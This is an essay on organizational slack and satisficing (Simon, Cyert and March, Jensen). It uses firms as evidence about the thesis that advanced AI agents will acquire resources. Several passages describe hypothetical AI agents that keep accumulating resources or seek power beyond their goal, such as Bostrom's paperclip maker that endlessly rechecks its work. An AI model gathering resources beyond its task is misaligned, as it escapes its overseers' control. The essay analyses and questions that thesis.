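# Do boundedly rational organizations hoard slack resources, and what does that imply for AI?

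## Slack, satisficing and the claim about AI

Organizational slack is the resources an organization has beyond what it needs to keep its workers, owners and other backers. A company with far more cash than bills has slack, and so does a ministry with more staff than its work requires. Management scholars have studied slack since the 1960s, often to find out whether it helps firms innovate or merely hides waste. It is also relevant to artificial intelligence (AI). Several researchers expect advanced AI agents to gather resources almost regardless of their goals, and they usually reason from an idealized agent that always picks the best option. Firms and public agencies fall well short of that ideal, so what they do with resources is indirect evidence about what other capable but imperfect agents might do.

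### Choosing what is good enough

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the idealized agent of economics, which knows all its options, foresees what each would bring, and can work out which is best. This agent is a maximizer. It takes the option with the highest V = Σ p·u(x), where the utility u(x) is a number for how much it values a possible outcome x, and p is the probability of that outcome.

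In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon found no evidence that people carry out the computations needed to find the best option in choices of any complexity. He proposed modeling a chooser with limited information, time and computing ability, an idea he named bounded rationality in 1957. A companion article in 1956 introduced the term "satisfice" to describe how such a chooser accepts an option that meets a standard instead of looking for the best one.

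Simon gives the example of someone selling a house, who receives offers one at a time and must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller sets an aspiration level, the standard an option must meet to count as good enough, at $15,000 (in 1950s prices) and takes the first offer that reaches it. The model assigns a value of 1 to every satisfactory price and 0 to every other price. It therefore values $16,000 and $25,000 equally, even though a seller would prefer $25,000. Simon's justification was that the seller may never have both offers at the same time.

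A maximizer could do better, as Simon showed in an appendix, by asking each day for exactly the sum he could expect to get if he refused that day's offers and chose optimally from then on. To compute that sum, he would need almost complete knowledge of how likely every later offer is. A seller without that knowledge starts high, watches the offers and adjusts the price until somebody meets it. This kind of shortcut can reduce the effort enormously. Simon tried a similar one on two chess positions, where looking sixteen moves ahead allows about 10²⁴ legal variations, and found that a player looking for a clearly won position had to examine fewer than 100.

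Businesses do behave like this. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) reviews a study of online used-car sales in which almost all dealers started with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sold. Two nearly identical cars at the same dealership could have different prices just because one had been there longer.

However, an agent that uses a fixed standard may be optimizing rather than satisficing. Artinger and colleagues point out that when a searcher knows the odds, the mathematically best strategy is often to set a threshold and take the first option above it. An outsider who sees a firm stop at a target therefore cannot tell from that alone whether its managers are satisficing or optimizing.

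Simon also explained why a chooser with limited rationality might care about what it has left after a choice. Each choice affects what is possible later, and nobody can plan the whole sequence. As a compromise, Simon suggested scoring each choice on its immediate pay-off and on the "position" in which it leaves the chooser, and gave saving and liquidity as examples. Reserves can therefore matter to an agent that does not maximize, as a rough substitute for working out a future that is too complicated to predict.

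### What counts as slack

Simon had suggested that a group could treat an option as satisfactory if it met every member's standard, and in 1963 Richard Cyert and James March built a theory of the firm on a similar idea. They saw the firm as a coalition of managers, workers, owners and others, each of whom stays only if the terms are good enough. *Organizational Slack, Structure, and Learning* (Suzuki, 2013) quotes their definition of slack as the difference between the resources an organization has and the "payments required to maintain the coalition". In conventional economic theory, that difference should be zero at equilibrium, yet even very successful organizations keep some slack.

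Cyert and March define slack by subtraction, which leaves open whether anybody wanted the surplus. Other scholars include a purpose in their definitions. L. J. Bourgeois, in a 1981 article that Suzuki also quotes, called slack a cushion that lets an organization adapt to internal and external pressure. Cyert and March's neutral definition is the better starting point here, because whether organizations hold slack for a purpose is part of the question.

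Slack comes in two forms. Unabsorbed slack, such as cash and marketable securities, can be put to any use at once. Unused credit also counts, though some researchers classify it separately as "potential slack". Absorbed slack is already part of the organization's costs, as surplus stock, spare machine capacity or more office staff than the work requires.

Take an imaginary print shop with ten employees that brings in $1,000,000 a year. Suppose that $940,000 would be just enough to keep the staff, the paper supplier, the bank and the owner from walking away. The shop has $60,000 of slack, and the owner can do several things with it:

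- Leave it in the bank. The slack is unabsorbed, and anyone who reads the accounts can see it.
- Raise everyone's pay by $6,000, though nobody was about to quit. The slack is now absorbed, and in the accounts it looks like an ordinary wage bill.
- Buy another press that runs one day a week. This too is absorbed slack, and on the balance sheet it looks like productive equipment.

The surplus is the same size in each case, but a researcher who measured slack by cash holdings would find it only when the owner keeps it in the bank. The forms also differ in how easily the owner can get the money back. The owner can use cash right away, but would have to find a buyer for the press, and the staff would fight a pay cut.

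Hoarding means gathering or keeping resources beyond what present commitments and known plans require, so having slack is not enough to count as hoarding. If the owner has already decided to open a second shop next spring and is saving for it, the $60,000 is slack but not hoarded. The owner would be hoarding if there were no such plan and the balance kept growing year after year.

### The claim about AI

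The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. One is to acquire resources. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on the paper, Omohundro (2009) used the example of a chess-playing robot. He argued that space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal, including chess. The robot would therefore try to take resources from others unless its designers were very careful, even though no one had given it a desire for wealth.

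The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because they raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. These means include acquiring resources, self-preservation, better technology, greater intelligence and keeping one's goals unchanged.

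Bostrom attached conditions to his claim about resources. Acquiring them may not be worth the effort for agents that have no easy way to get them, lack the technology to use them, or compete with others of similar power. Ordinary firms are in this position, since they pay for what they acquire and have rivals. A firm that stopped accumulating resources at a modest level would therefore not refute Bostrom, whose strongest predictions concern a superintelligence without serious opposition.

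Omohundro's argument depends on maximizing. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), a later statement of it, derives the subgoals about resources directly from the aim of maximizing expected utility. In the lecture, he explained why he thought AI systems would end up with that aim even if they did not start with it. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can keep paying to travel in circles without ending up anywhere better by his own standards, and others can exploit him. Competitors punish such flaws in people and firms, but only the ones they have already found. Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI would search itself for every possible weakness and remove those that did not take too many resources to fix, so that in the limit it would behave as a maximizer.

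Bostrom shares the conclusion about resources but did not find this kind of pressure so strong. An agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever exploiter, or that declines to bet, loses little by being somewhat inconsistent and saves mental effort. If that is right, a capable agent could remain boundedly rational for a long time.

Whether an AI agent maximizes or satisfices matters a good deal, as an example in one of Bostrom's footnotes shows. An AI agent has the modest goal of making 32 paperclips and makes them. If it is a maximizer, it is still not perfectly certain that it has succeeded, so it uses more resources to recount the clips, then to inspect them, then to test the inspection. Each check adds less certainty than the one before. But the agent keeps checking and acquiring resources as long as doing so doesn't sacrifice anything it cares about and no other action has a higher expected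 utility. Suppose the first count makes the agent 99 percent sure and the second 99.9 percent. A maximizer has a reason to make the second count and every count after that, whereas an agent that satisfices with a standard of 99 percent stops after the first.

So a small goal does not limit an agent that maximizes its chance of reaching the goal. The agent would also need a standard for when that chance is high enough. The literature does not always make this distinction. Some of the models that Artinger and colleagues survey as satisficing maximize the probability of hitting a target, as the paperclip maker does. A true satisficer can also grab resources, because it carries out the first acceptable plan it finds, and that plan may include doing so.

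If only maximizers gather resources without limit, the worry about AI depends on whether AI systems are, or will become, maximizers. The worry applies more widely if agents that don't maximize gather them too. Firms and agencies are the obvious test case because they are powerful and pursue goals over decades without maximizing.

### Useful, pursued, or pursued to catastrophe

Bostrom's thesis runs together several things that Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates into claims of rising strength:

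- **Goal Realization.** Certain means would raise the chance that an agent achieves its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power over its future.

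Thorstad, a philosopher, accepts that money serves many goals, including his own. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. His example separates Goal Realization, which concerns what would help achieve a goal, from Goal Pursuit, which concerns what an agent with many goals will actually do. The gap between Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is even larger. Most people want their salary, few would rob a bank for more, and hardly anyone seeks control of the world, in part because most people find the prospect unappealing. Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments, including a family of mathematical theorems about power-seeking, do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim on which arguments for existential risk from power-seeking AI depend.

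The bank robbery example is most persuasive when applied to agents with several goals that constrain one another, and much less so when applied to the paperclip maker, which has only one goal. Thorstad also mentions but sets aside the most important doubt here, which is whether we should model AI agents as optimizing goals at all.

Organizations are most informative about Goal Pursuit, because there are decades of data on whether agents that settle for good enough still go after more than they need. They are less informative about the usefulness of money, which is already obvious, and about Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, since no firm has come near the degree of control it describes.

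### Four outcomes under one word

People who say that an organization "hoards" may have quite different things in mind. The print shop could end up with any of these:

| Outcome | What it is | In the print shop |
|---|---|---|
| Idle reserves | Resources that stand ready and unused | $60,000 in the bank |
| Absorbed slack | Surplus built into costs | Generous pay, or a press that mostly stands still |
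| Expansion | More staff, sites, budget or lines of work | A second shop across town |
| Influence | The ability to affect what others do | A loan to the paper supplier, who then depends on the shop's goodwill |

Idle reserves, absorbed slack, expansion and influence do not rise and fall together. Opening a second shop uses up cash, so a study that tracked only bank balances would record the expansion as a decline in hoarding. Absorbed slack, such as a pay rise, leaves the shop with fewer resources to act with, so it is a poor match for what Omohundro and Bostrom describe. Idle reserves and expansion are closer to resource acquisition in their sense. Influence is closest to the power over people that worries the writers Thorstad criticizes, and a large cash balance is weak evidence of it.

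How an organization came to hold its slack also matters. A print shop that lands a big order in December and closes the year with $60,000 in the bank has money left over. Another shop may reach the same balance because its owner skipped a dividend and passed up a chance to pay off a loan cheaply. That owner sought the money, but the bank balance alone doesn't show it. To tell the shops apart, we need to know whether someone gave something up to get or keep the reserve, and whether the balance still grows when holding it is costly.

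Readers of any study of firms, agencies or AI systems therefore need to check which of the four outcomes it measured and whether the resources were sought or merely left over. Instrumental convergence is a thesis about seeking resources, so the December order doesn't support it, even though the owner can spend that $60,000 as freely as if he had pursued it all year.

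## How satisficing produces slack

An organization can end up with a surplus even if nobody is trying to build one. Cyert and March explained how in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), drawing on Simon's ideas and on March and Simon's *Organizations* (1958). Their explanation assumes that people settle for good enough, and that their idea of good enough changes more slowly than business conditions do.

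### Members who want different things

Cyert and March's coalition includes suppliers, customers and tax collectors as well as the firm's staff and owners, and its members want different things from the firm. The idea came partly from Chester Barnard's 1938 book *The Functions of the Executive*, which described an organization as a set of exchanges with the people who work for it, fund it or buy from it. In *To What Extent Is Slack Conditioned on Munificence?*, Sigerstad (2004) traces the concept of slack from Barnard onward.

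Cyert and March thought that contracts never settle every conflict among a firm's members in advance, so the firm does not act as a single decision maker. In their theory, as summarized in *A note on Cyert and March (1963) and Penrose (1959)* (Pitelis, 2007), individuals and groups keep renegotiating, and the firm copes by attending to one goal at a time and relying on rules of thumb. For example, it might give the factory its long production runs this quarter and the sales staff their wider range of products the next. Such a firm has no single quantity to maximize, even if its managers could do the computation.

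What it has instead is a set of aspiration levels. Luo and Shinkle (2024) list the three reference points from which a firm sets them in Cyert and March's theory: its past aspiration, its own past performance and the past performance of comparable organizations. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted average:

A(next) = a·A(now) + b·P(now) + c·C(now), with a + b + c = 1

Here A is the aspiration level, P is the firm's own result and C is the result of its peers. Suppose the owner of the print shop was aiming for sales of $1,000,000. The shop sold $1,100,000 and similar shops averaged $1,050,000. With weights of 0.5 on A, 0.3 on P and 0.2 on C, next year's target is $1,040,000, which is higher than the old target but lower than the shop's latest sales.

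March and Simon had described a similar process for individuals. *The March-Simon-Model of Adaptive Motivated Behavior* (2022) presents their model, which connects aspiration, expected reward, satisfaction and search. Dissatisfied people search, and searching raises the reward they expect. A higher expected reward makes them more satisfied, but it also raises their aspirations, which makes them less satisfied again. People who satisfice therefore want more as they get more, but with a delay, and slack depends on that delay.

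### Search that starts with a problem

While results meet the aspiration level, members have little reason to look for anything better. When results fall short, they start what Cyert and March called problemistic search. Suzuki quotes their description of this search as beginning "in the neighborhood of the problem symptom" and near the current way of doing things. The sales department deals with a missed sales target, for example, and the manufacturing department with poor yields. The search stops at the first adequate answer, so nobody learns whether a more distant option would have been much better.

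Experience helps keep the search local. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, describe how organizations become more likely to repeat a routine that has met a target and less likely to repeat one that has missed. Levinthal and March (1981), in *A model of adaptive organizational search*, distinguish between refining an existing technology and inventing a new one. These compete for the same time and money. March (1991), in *Exploration and exploitation*, points out that exploring new alternatives slows improvement in the existing ones. For example, a printer who spends the spring testing digital presses has less time to get better at running the old one.

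Comparison with other firms can also start a search, but the search may not find a good solution, because managers can know that a rival earns more without knowing how. Zeijen et al. (2025), in *Signposts for problemistic search*, note that a firm that has fallen behind its peers still has to discover its alternatives as it goes along.

A firm that searches this way is not very ambitious about collecting resources. It seeks more money when it is short of its target, and it may miss a large opportunity in a year when sales are fine.

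### Why a surplus appears

A firm's income can jump within a few months, but its members renegotiate wages, dividends and supply prices only occasionally, often without knowing how much more the firm could pay. So in good times, income grows faster than members' demands. In 1959 Cyert and March wrote that "when the environment outruns aspiration-level adjustment", the organization secures, or at least could secure, more resources than its members demand.

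Cyert and March added that the organization does not obtain some of the resources available to it, a point that Sigerstad thinks later writers have often overlooked. Good conditions therefore leave a satisficing firm with a surplus and also let it ignore money it could have had, whereas a maximizer that could use the extra money would collect it.

Much of what comes in goes out to members. Cyert and March's examples of slack include dividends higher than shareholders require, prices lower than customers would accept, wages higher than needed to keep the staff, and perquisites for executives. Almost every participant gets some of this at one time or another. Most of it is spending or absorbed slack, and those who receive it may not see it as surplus. It may also stop being surplus. Sigerstad suggests that members may come to treat a generous payment as the minimum they will accept, and then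 the firm can no longer cut it without losing them.

When conditions worsen, the members bargain again and cut into the excess payments. The cuts need not fall on whoever gained most in the good years. *Organizational slack, search antecedents, and R&D* (Suzuki, 2015) explains that research is especially exposed to cuts because its contribution to the firm's main goals is hard to calculate.

Cyert and March thought that slack stabilized firms. In good years it absorbs part of the extra income, so aspirations rise more slowly. In bad years it provides emergency resources, so the firm can keep meeting its existing aspirations. These benefits need not be the reason slack exists, and Cyert and March reported "no significant evidence for the conscious rationalization of slack in business firms".

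### An illustration with numbers

A small model shows how the delay produces a surplus. It is an illustration with invented figures, not a model that Cyert and March published. Let R be the resources an organization receives in a period and D the demands its members make, so that slack is S = R − D. In each period the members notice part of the gap and raise their demands by a share k of it:

D(next) = D(now) + k·[R(now) − D(now)]

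This is the earlier weighted average without peers. R and D both start at 100, and k is 0.3. R then rises to 120 and stays there.

| Period | Resources | Demands | Slack | Reserve if all slack is saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 120 | 106 | 14 | 34 |
| 3 | 120 | 110.2 | 9.8 | 43.8 |
| 4 | 120 | 113.1 | 6.9 | 50.7 |
| 5 | 120 | 115.2 | 4.8 | 55.5 |
| Much later | 120 | 120 | 0 | 66.7 |

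Slack shrinks by 30 percent each period because the members claim that share of the remaining gap. Total slack over all periods is 20/0.3, or about 67. An organization that saves all its slack ends up with a reserve of that size, while one that spends the same slack each period on parties and bonuses ends up with none.

Steady growth changes the result. If R rises by 3 every period, slack settles at the level where demands also rise by 3 each period. That happens when 0.3 × S = 3, so S = 10, and demands never catch up with R. If the organization saves its slack, the reserve now grows by about 10 every period for as long as R keeps growing. The saving rule produces this increase even if nobody wants a larger reserve than before.

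When resources grow at a constant percentage rate r per period, slack settles at a share r/(k + r) of them. That share is about 9 percent when growth is 3 percent a period, and 25 percent when growth is 10 percent. A fast-growing firm can therefore appear to hoard slack when its members are just slow to notice how well it is doing.

If resources in the first example drop to 105 in the fourth period instead of staying at 120, the organization is short by 8.1, because demands have reached 113.1. If members lower their demands as readily as they raised them, the shortfalls eventually total about 27, and the saved reserve of 43.8 covers them with almost 17 left. But people often resist a pay cut more than they welcome a raise. If members give up only a tenth of the gap each period, the shortfalls would eventually total 81, and the reserve runs out in the eighth lean period. Without any savings,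 the organization would have to cut payments or borrow at once.

The model ignores the fact that members can respond to the reserve as well as to income. A union that sees 50 in the bank has a good argument for a raise. Cyert and March's remark about slack holding back aspirations suggests that a surplus lasts longer when it is hard to see, for instance as spare staff or generous stock levels. If so, a coalition that satisfices will tend to hold its slack as inflated costs rather than cash.

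The model doesn't specify whether the organization stores its slack or spends it. Cyert and March were not much clearer. Sigerstad observes that their account covers excess payments to members but is vague about where the organization keeps uncommitted resources. A chapter in the 1963 edition, omitted from the 1992 edition, comes close to describing accumulation. According to Sigerstad, it seems to count inventory above the minimum as slack and describes a tendency for firms to increase their inventory, but only up to a maximum.

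In this theory, slack is a by-product of satisficing that may later serve as a buffer. It becomes hoarding only if somebody decides to keep the surplus, and satisficing alone gives them no reason to.

### Slack that pays for search

Slack can also lead a firm to innovate more. Cyert and March had predicted that unsuccessful firms would innovate more than successful ones, because people search when results are poor. Pitelis recounts that the evidence available in the early 1960s did not support this. Cyert and March answered that "success tends to breed slack", and that slack funds projects that some department badly wants but managers would reject if money were tight.

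Later writers call this slack search. In an earlier review, Suzuki expects it to favor exploring new fields, and problemistic search to favor improving the current business. When an organization has money to spare, it lowers its standard for approving projects and puts less pressure on them to show a quick return. The owner of the print shop might fix a jamming press after a bad year, but let an employee try printing on fabric after a good one.

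Pitelis argues that this account lacks a general reason for firms to use slack productively. Slack can pay for innovation, but an influential department may prefer new offices. Pitelis finds a reason in the work of the economist Edith Penrose, who argued in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) that firms always have unused resources. They cannot buy machines or hire people in exactly the quantities they need, and their staff learn to do the same work in less time. Since the firm is already paying for these resources, putting them to a new use costs almost nothing, so managers look for ways to expand.

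Penrose's firm comes closer to the resource-seeking agent of the AI literature than Cyert and March's does, because its surplus gives managers a motive to grow. But Penrose also assumed that firms pursue the highest long-run profit they can feasibly get, even with uncertainty and limited rationality. Pitelis notes that the process would break down without some such profit motive. Slack therefore leads to expansion only if the firm's goal is open-ended, or nearly so, since a firm that only wanted to reach last year's profit could leave its spare press idle.

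### By-product or cushion?

In his 1981 article, L. J. Bourgeois gave managers a larger role. He listed four functions of slack: keeping people in the organization, resolving conflicts, protecting the flow of work from disruption, and making strategic or creative behavior easier. A manager who knows about these benefits may build slack on purpose.

Some organizations clearly do hoard slack. *Organizational Slack or Goldilocks and the Three Budgets* (Bowman, 2007) advises non-profits to budget for a surplus as insurance against a deficit, starting at 1 percent of revenue, then moving to 2 and 3 percent, or more if their funding is unreliable. Bowman also complains that too many organizations get their margin by deliberately underestimating revenue and overestimating expenses. In business, 80 percent of managers admit to putting slack in their budgets, according to a 1998 research review by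 Dunk and Nouri, cited by Sigerstad.

That figure is hard to reconcile with Cyert and March's statement that they had seen no conscious rationalization of slack. It doesn't quite refute them, though, because slack can be deliberate in a department's budget and still be a by-product at the level of the firm. A department head who asks for 5 percent more than the department needs is planning slack for one department. If twenty department heads do the same, the firm has a large surplus. No one chose the total, and top management may not know how large it is.

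In 1966 the economist Harvey Leibenstein offered a less flattering account of slack, under the name X-inefficiency. Firms often get less out of their workers and equipment than they could, and lost human effort is especially hard to monitor. This kind of slack is different from a reserve. If the print shop's staff work at half speed, the shop could have produced more, but the owner has no extra brochures to draw on in a bad year and can only try to get people to work faster from then on. An organization full of this slack has wasted resources, so a study that treats its surplus staff as accumulated resources counts a loss as a gain.

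A satisficer can also build a cushion deliberately without becoming a maximizer. The owner of the print shop could decide that three months' wages in the bank is enough, save until the account reaches that sum, and then stop. According to Suzuki's later review, Palmer and Wiseman argued in 1999 that organizations try to maintain a certain amount of slack and start searching when they fall below it. Such a firm does seek resources, which makes it an example of Goal Pursuit in Thorstad's sense, but only until it reaches its target.

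That standard may not limit the reserve firmly. If the aspiration level for reserves follows past results and peers, as other aspiration levels do, a few lucky years could make six months' wages seem normal, and a cautious rival could push the figure higher. A satisficer with a rising standard might accumulate reserves for a long time. Cyert and March's theory allows for this but does not predict it, and any particular target needs a further explanation, such as precaution, managers' own aims or the pressure to survive.

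### What could prove the theory wrong

The clearest prediction is that slack should grow when resources rise faster than demands and shrink when conditions deteriorate. In 1979 the sociologist Howard Aldrich suggested something closer to the opposite, that organizations probably stockpile and hoard less in rich environments than in lean ones. Sigerstad's own study of car manufacturers and their suppliers found that good or bad times explained little of the rise and fall of slack, and that a firm's earlier slack was a far better predictor.

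Cyert and March said that firms may leave available resources uncollected, so a firm that builds no slack in a boom does not contradict their theory. According to Sigerstad, the theory would be contradicted if some firms built slack while similar firms in the same environment ran it down. One could answer that the firms' members adjust their demands at different speeds, but a researcher would then have to measure those speeds separately, because otherwise the theory could explain any pattern.

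The explanation can also be tested on firms that have stopped growing. In the illustration, slack fades once resources stop rising, so a firm whose income has been flat for twenty years should have little slack left, apart from what it saved earlier. If such firms still take in much more than their members require, something other than slow adjustment must be keeping members' demands down, perhaps managers with enough power to refuse them.

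Cyert and March made their theory's predictions about search harder to refute when they added slack search, because both failure and success can now lead to innovation. The theory can still be tested on the kind of innovation. Poor results should lead to repairs close to current practice, and slack should lead to experiments further from it. Evidence that firms search just as widely whether or not they have met their targets would also count against the theory. In *Structuring the situation*, Greve considers the process well understood at the level of the organization, but less so at the level of the individuals who carry it out.

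All of these tests are difficult because slack is counted from the smallest payment that would have kept a supplier or an engineer from leaving, and nobody can observe that payment. Bourgeois and Jitendra Singh therefore proposed in 1983 to track relative changes in slack from year to year. Computer simulations avoid the problem because the modeler sets the quantities. *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model* reports simulations of two competing firms with slack and pressure as explicit quantities. The simulated firms' behavior was consistent with five of eight general facts about industries with few sellers, and partly consistent with two more. This is evidence that Cyert and March's rules can produce a realistic-looking industry, although different rules might do so too.

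The by-product view would be hard to defend if managers regularly gave something up to build slack when they had little to spare. Sigerstad mentions two press reports of roughly this behavior, from 2000 and 2002. In one, an organization hired staff while conditions were poor because it feared it could not find them once business recovered. In the other, a company in a struggling industry ordered equipment it did not yet need because it expected shortages later. Slow-moving demands cannot explain either decision, because the managers were spending money to prepare for a shortage.

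## Other reasons organizations hold reserves: precaution, managers' aims and survival

A manager who spends money now to prepare for a shortage may be doing what a maximizer would do, so a reserve is evidence of satisficing only if other explanations for it fail. Economists have three well-developed ones: running short is expensive, managers like to control resources, and firms that keep little in reserve tend to go out of business.

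### Cash as insurance

In 1996 Chrysler's management made peace with Kirk Kerkorian, an investor who had been trying to take over the company. As part of the deal, Chrysler promised to return to its shareholders all cash and marketable securities above $7.5 billion. Opler, Pinkowitz and colleagues (1999) open *The determinants and implications of corporate cash holdings* with this case and ask how much cash is enough.

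A firm needs a reserve because it cannot raise money instantly and at no cost. Selling shares or arranging a loan is expensive, and part of the cost is fixed, so firms do it rarely and rely on the reserve in between. Investors also know less about a firm than its managers do, so they offer a low price in case the shares are worth less than they seem. Managers may then drop a profitable project rather than sell shares too cheaply. Opler and colleagues count a firm as short of liquid assets if it has to cut investment or dividends, or raise funds by selling securities or assets.

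Holding cash also costs money, because firms accept a lower return on assets they can spend at once and governments tax the interest twice, first in the company and again when it reaches the shareholders. A firm that maximizes its owners' wealth therefore adds to its reserve until holding one more dollar would cost as much as that dollar saves on average.

A simple version of this rule takes a few symbols. A firm holds a reserve h, and each dollar of it costs c a year. The firm will need an uncertain sum N, and every dollar it lacks causes a loss L. Its expected cost for the year is

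c·h + L·E[max(N − h, 0)]

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen. An extra dollar of reserve costs c for certain, but saves L only if the need turns out to be greater than h. The expected cost is therefore lowest where

c = L·P(N > h)

With a carrying cost of 2 percent and a loss of 40 cents per missing dollar, the firm should keep adding cash until the chance of needing one more dollar falls to 0.02/0.40, or 5 percent. When that chance is 10 percent, the extra dollar saves 4 cents on average, more than the 2 cents it costs to hold, but when the chance is 1 percent, it saves only 0.4 cents.

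Suppose that the print shop's unexpected cash needs over a year follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $30,000. The owner's best reserve then depends on the circumstances as follows (the figures are invented):

| Circumstances | Chance of a shortfall at which the owner stops | Best reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying cost 2%, loss 40 cents per missing dollar | 5% | $49,000 |
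| Needs vary twice as much | 5% | $99,000 |
| Loss is ten times as large ($4) | 0.5% | $77,000 |
| Carrying cost doubles to 4% | 10% | $38,000 |
| Carrying cost falls to 0.02% | 0.05% | $99,000 |

Doubling the uncertainty doubles the reserve, while a tenfold increase in the loss raises it by just over half. In every row, the owner stops saving at some point because holding cash costs something. If holding it were free, the owner would have a reason to cover every conceivable need, and a bell curve sets no upper limit on needs. A maximizer with a precautionary motive therefore saves without limit only if reserves are free, as extra resources are for Bostrom's paperclip maker.

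Using the precautionary model, Opler and colleagues expect firms to hold more cash when their cash flow is volatile, their investment opportunities are good, or their assets are too specialized to sell easily. They expect firms to hold less when they could trim the dividend, sell a side business or hedge risks cheaply. A satisficer whose target follows last year's balance and its peers' balances would react to such differences late or not at all. But a satisficer that once came close to bankruptcy in a volatile trade might settle on nearly the reserve the model predicts by trial and error. A better test of the model is therefore whether a firm trims its reserve when the cost of holding cash rises, even though nothing has gone wrong.

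Another view, the financing hierarchy, is that firms have no cash target. They prefer to pay for things out of earnings, then by borrowing, and only as a last resort by selling new shares. So cash piles up or debt falls in good years, and the reverse happens in bad ones. It doesn't matter whether cash or debt changes, because an extra dollar of cash and an extra dollar of debt cancel out. Cash is then a by-product, much like slack in Cyert and March. Opler and colleagues object that holding cash usually costs something, so a firm that lets it accumulate will eventually have too much, and its shareholders would be better off with the money. If managers still don't pay it out, they are either not maximizing or maximizing something other than shareholders' wealth.

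### Managers with aims of their own

Oliver Williamson took his doctorate at Carnegie, where Simon, Cyert and March worked, but he kept the assumption that decision-makers maximize. In *Microanalytic Business History*, he recalls that his dissertation, published in 1964, took up a question from the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means about whether there is any reason to assume that the people who control a modern corporation will run it for its stockholders. Williamson assumed that managers are often in effective control and maximize their own utility, of which profit is only one part.

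The other parts are things managers like to spend money on, mainly staff and perquisites. Williamson (1972) calls this liking "expense preference". Koutsoyiannis (1975) explains in *O. Williamson's Model of Managerial Discretion* that it has a limit, because stockholders and the financial market require a minimum profit for dividends, and managers who do not deliver it put their jobs at risk. In the model, managers choose staff spending S and perquisites M to maximize U(S, M, π − π₀), where π is profit and π₀ is the minimum.

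Suppose the owner of the print shop moves abroad and hires a manager. The manager enjoys running a big team, and values each dollar of staff spending as much as 20 cents of profit, on top of what the staff earn for the shop. The owner would have hired until the last dollar spent on staff brought in a dollar, but the manager keeps hiring until it brings in only 80 cents. An outsider would see absorbed slack of the kind Cyert and March described, but this manager has calculated the surplus precisely. If the owner demands more profit than the manager's favorite plan would yield, the manager already knows which jobs to cut and doesn't need to search.

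Williamson thought some of his data supported the model, and then looked for what might restrain such managers. Competition for capital had many limitations as a check, and competition for customers was arguably weak in industries with a few dominant firms. The historian Alfred Chandler's *Strategy and Structure* suggested another check. Large American companies had reorganized themselves into semi-autonomous divisions under a general office, which monitored the divisions and moved cash to the ones that used it best. Williamson was broadly persuaded and began to play down managerial discretion. His reasoning is convincing for division heads, who now have an informed superior, but less so for the executives in the general office, because the new structure puts nobody above them. William Niskanen's budget-maximizing official is a similar figure in the public sector to Williamson's manager.

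Michael Jensen makes a version of this argument about cash. *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) defines free cash flow as the cash left after a firm has funded every project worth more than it costs. Shareholders would be better off receiving this money, but managers have several reasons to keep it. A payout reduces the resources they control and makes it more likely that they will later have to ask investors for money and let them inspect the firm's plans. Growth gives managers more power, tends to raise their pay, and creates the senior posts a firm needs if it rewards middle managers with promotions.

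Jensen cites a study by Gordon Donaldson of 12 large American firms, whose managers tried to maximize "the aggregate purchasing power available to management for strategic purposes", which Donaldson called corporate wealth, rather than profit or the value of the firm. Omohundro and Bostrom expect much the same of AI agents, since purchasing power is useful for almost any strategy. But Donaldson's managers were maximizing purchasing power, so they are not evidence about satisficers.

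The oil industry was Jensen's main case. Crude oil prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s. Then consumption fell, people stopped expecting further price increases, and exploration became more expensive. The industry had too much capacity but was still very profitable. In 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion, 28 percent of the total for the 200 firms in one survey. Managers continued to explore instead of paying out the surplus, even though estimates of the value of their finds ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents for every dollar spent. They also bought companies in other industries. Mobil went into retailing and Exxon into office equipment, and these acquisitions were among the least successful of the decade.

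Jensen thought debt could solve the problem. Managers can promise higher dividends and cut them later, but if they borrow to buy back shares and then miss a payment, the lenders can take the firm to bankruptcy court. He also thought firms rarely shrink without a crisis, because canceling projects threatens the careers of the people who work on them. A hostile takeover bid can create such a crisis. Three large oil mergers led the firms to take on debt, pay out capital and cut exploration, and shareholders gained more than $17 billion in total from the mergers.

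Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, calls Jensen's work on agency theory the cornerstone of modern corporate finance, and *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* says his 1986 analysis radically transformed how economists understand payouts. But the oil case is weaker evidence for his theory than it appears from the sums involved. The shareholders' gains show that investors thought the cash would do more good elsewhere, but not that managers knew this and kept it anyway. Managers who had succeeded for years by looking for oil might have kept looking out of habit, as we would expect from Levitt and March's account of routines. Jensen himself blames the failed acquisitions partly on bad luck and lack of expertise. He also wrote that he had found no data inconsistent with the theory, but it covers poor investments, bad acquisitions and inefficiency,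 so almost any badly run, cash-rich firm would fit it.

In Jensen's theory, managers mostly spend the surplus, so it predicts expansion more clearly than idle reserves. A company run this way might have very little cash because it has just bought a chain of shops. But the same motives can also lead managers to hold cash. Opler and colleagues point out that cash makes a firm less risky and gives its managers more discretion, so managers may put too much weight on precaution. If outsiders question the reserve, managers can sensibly defend it as protection against bad years.

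### Why firms that pay out the most die out

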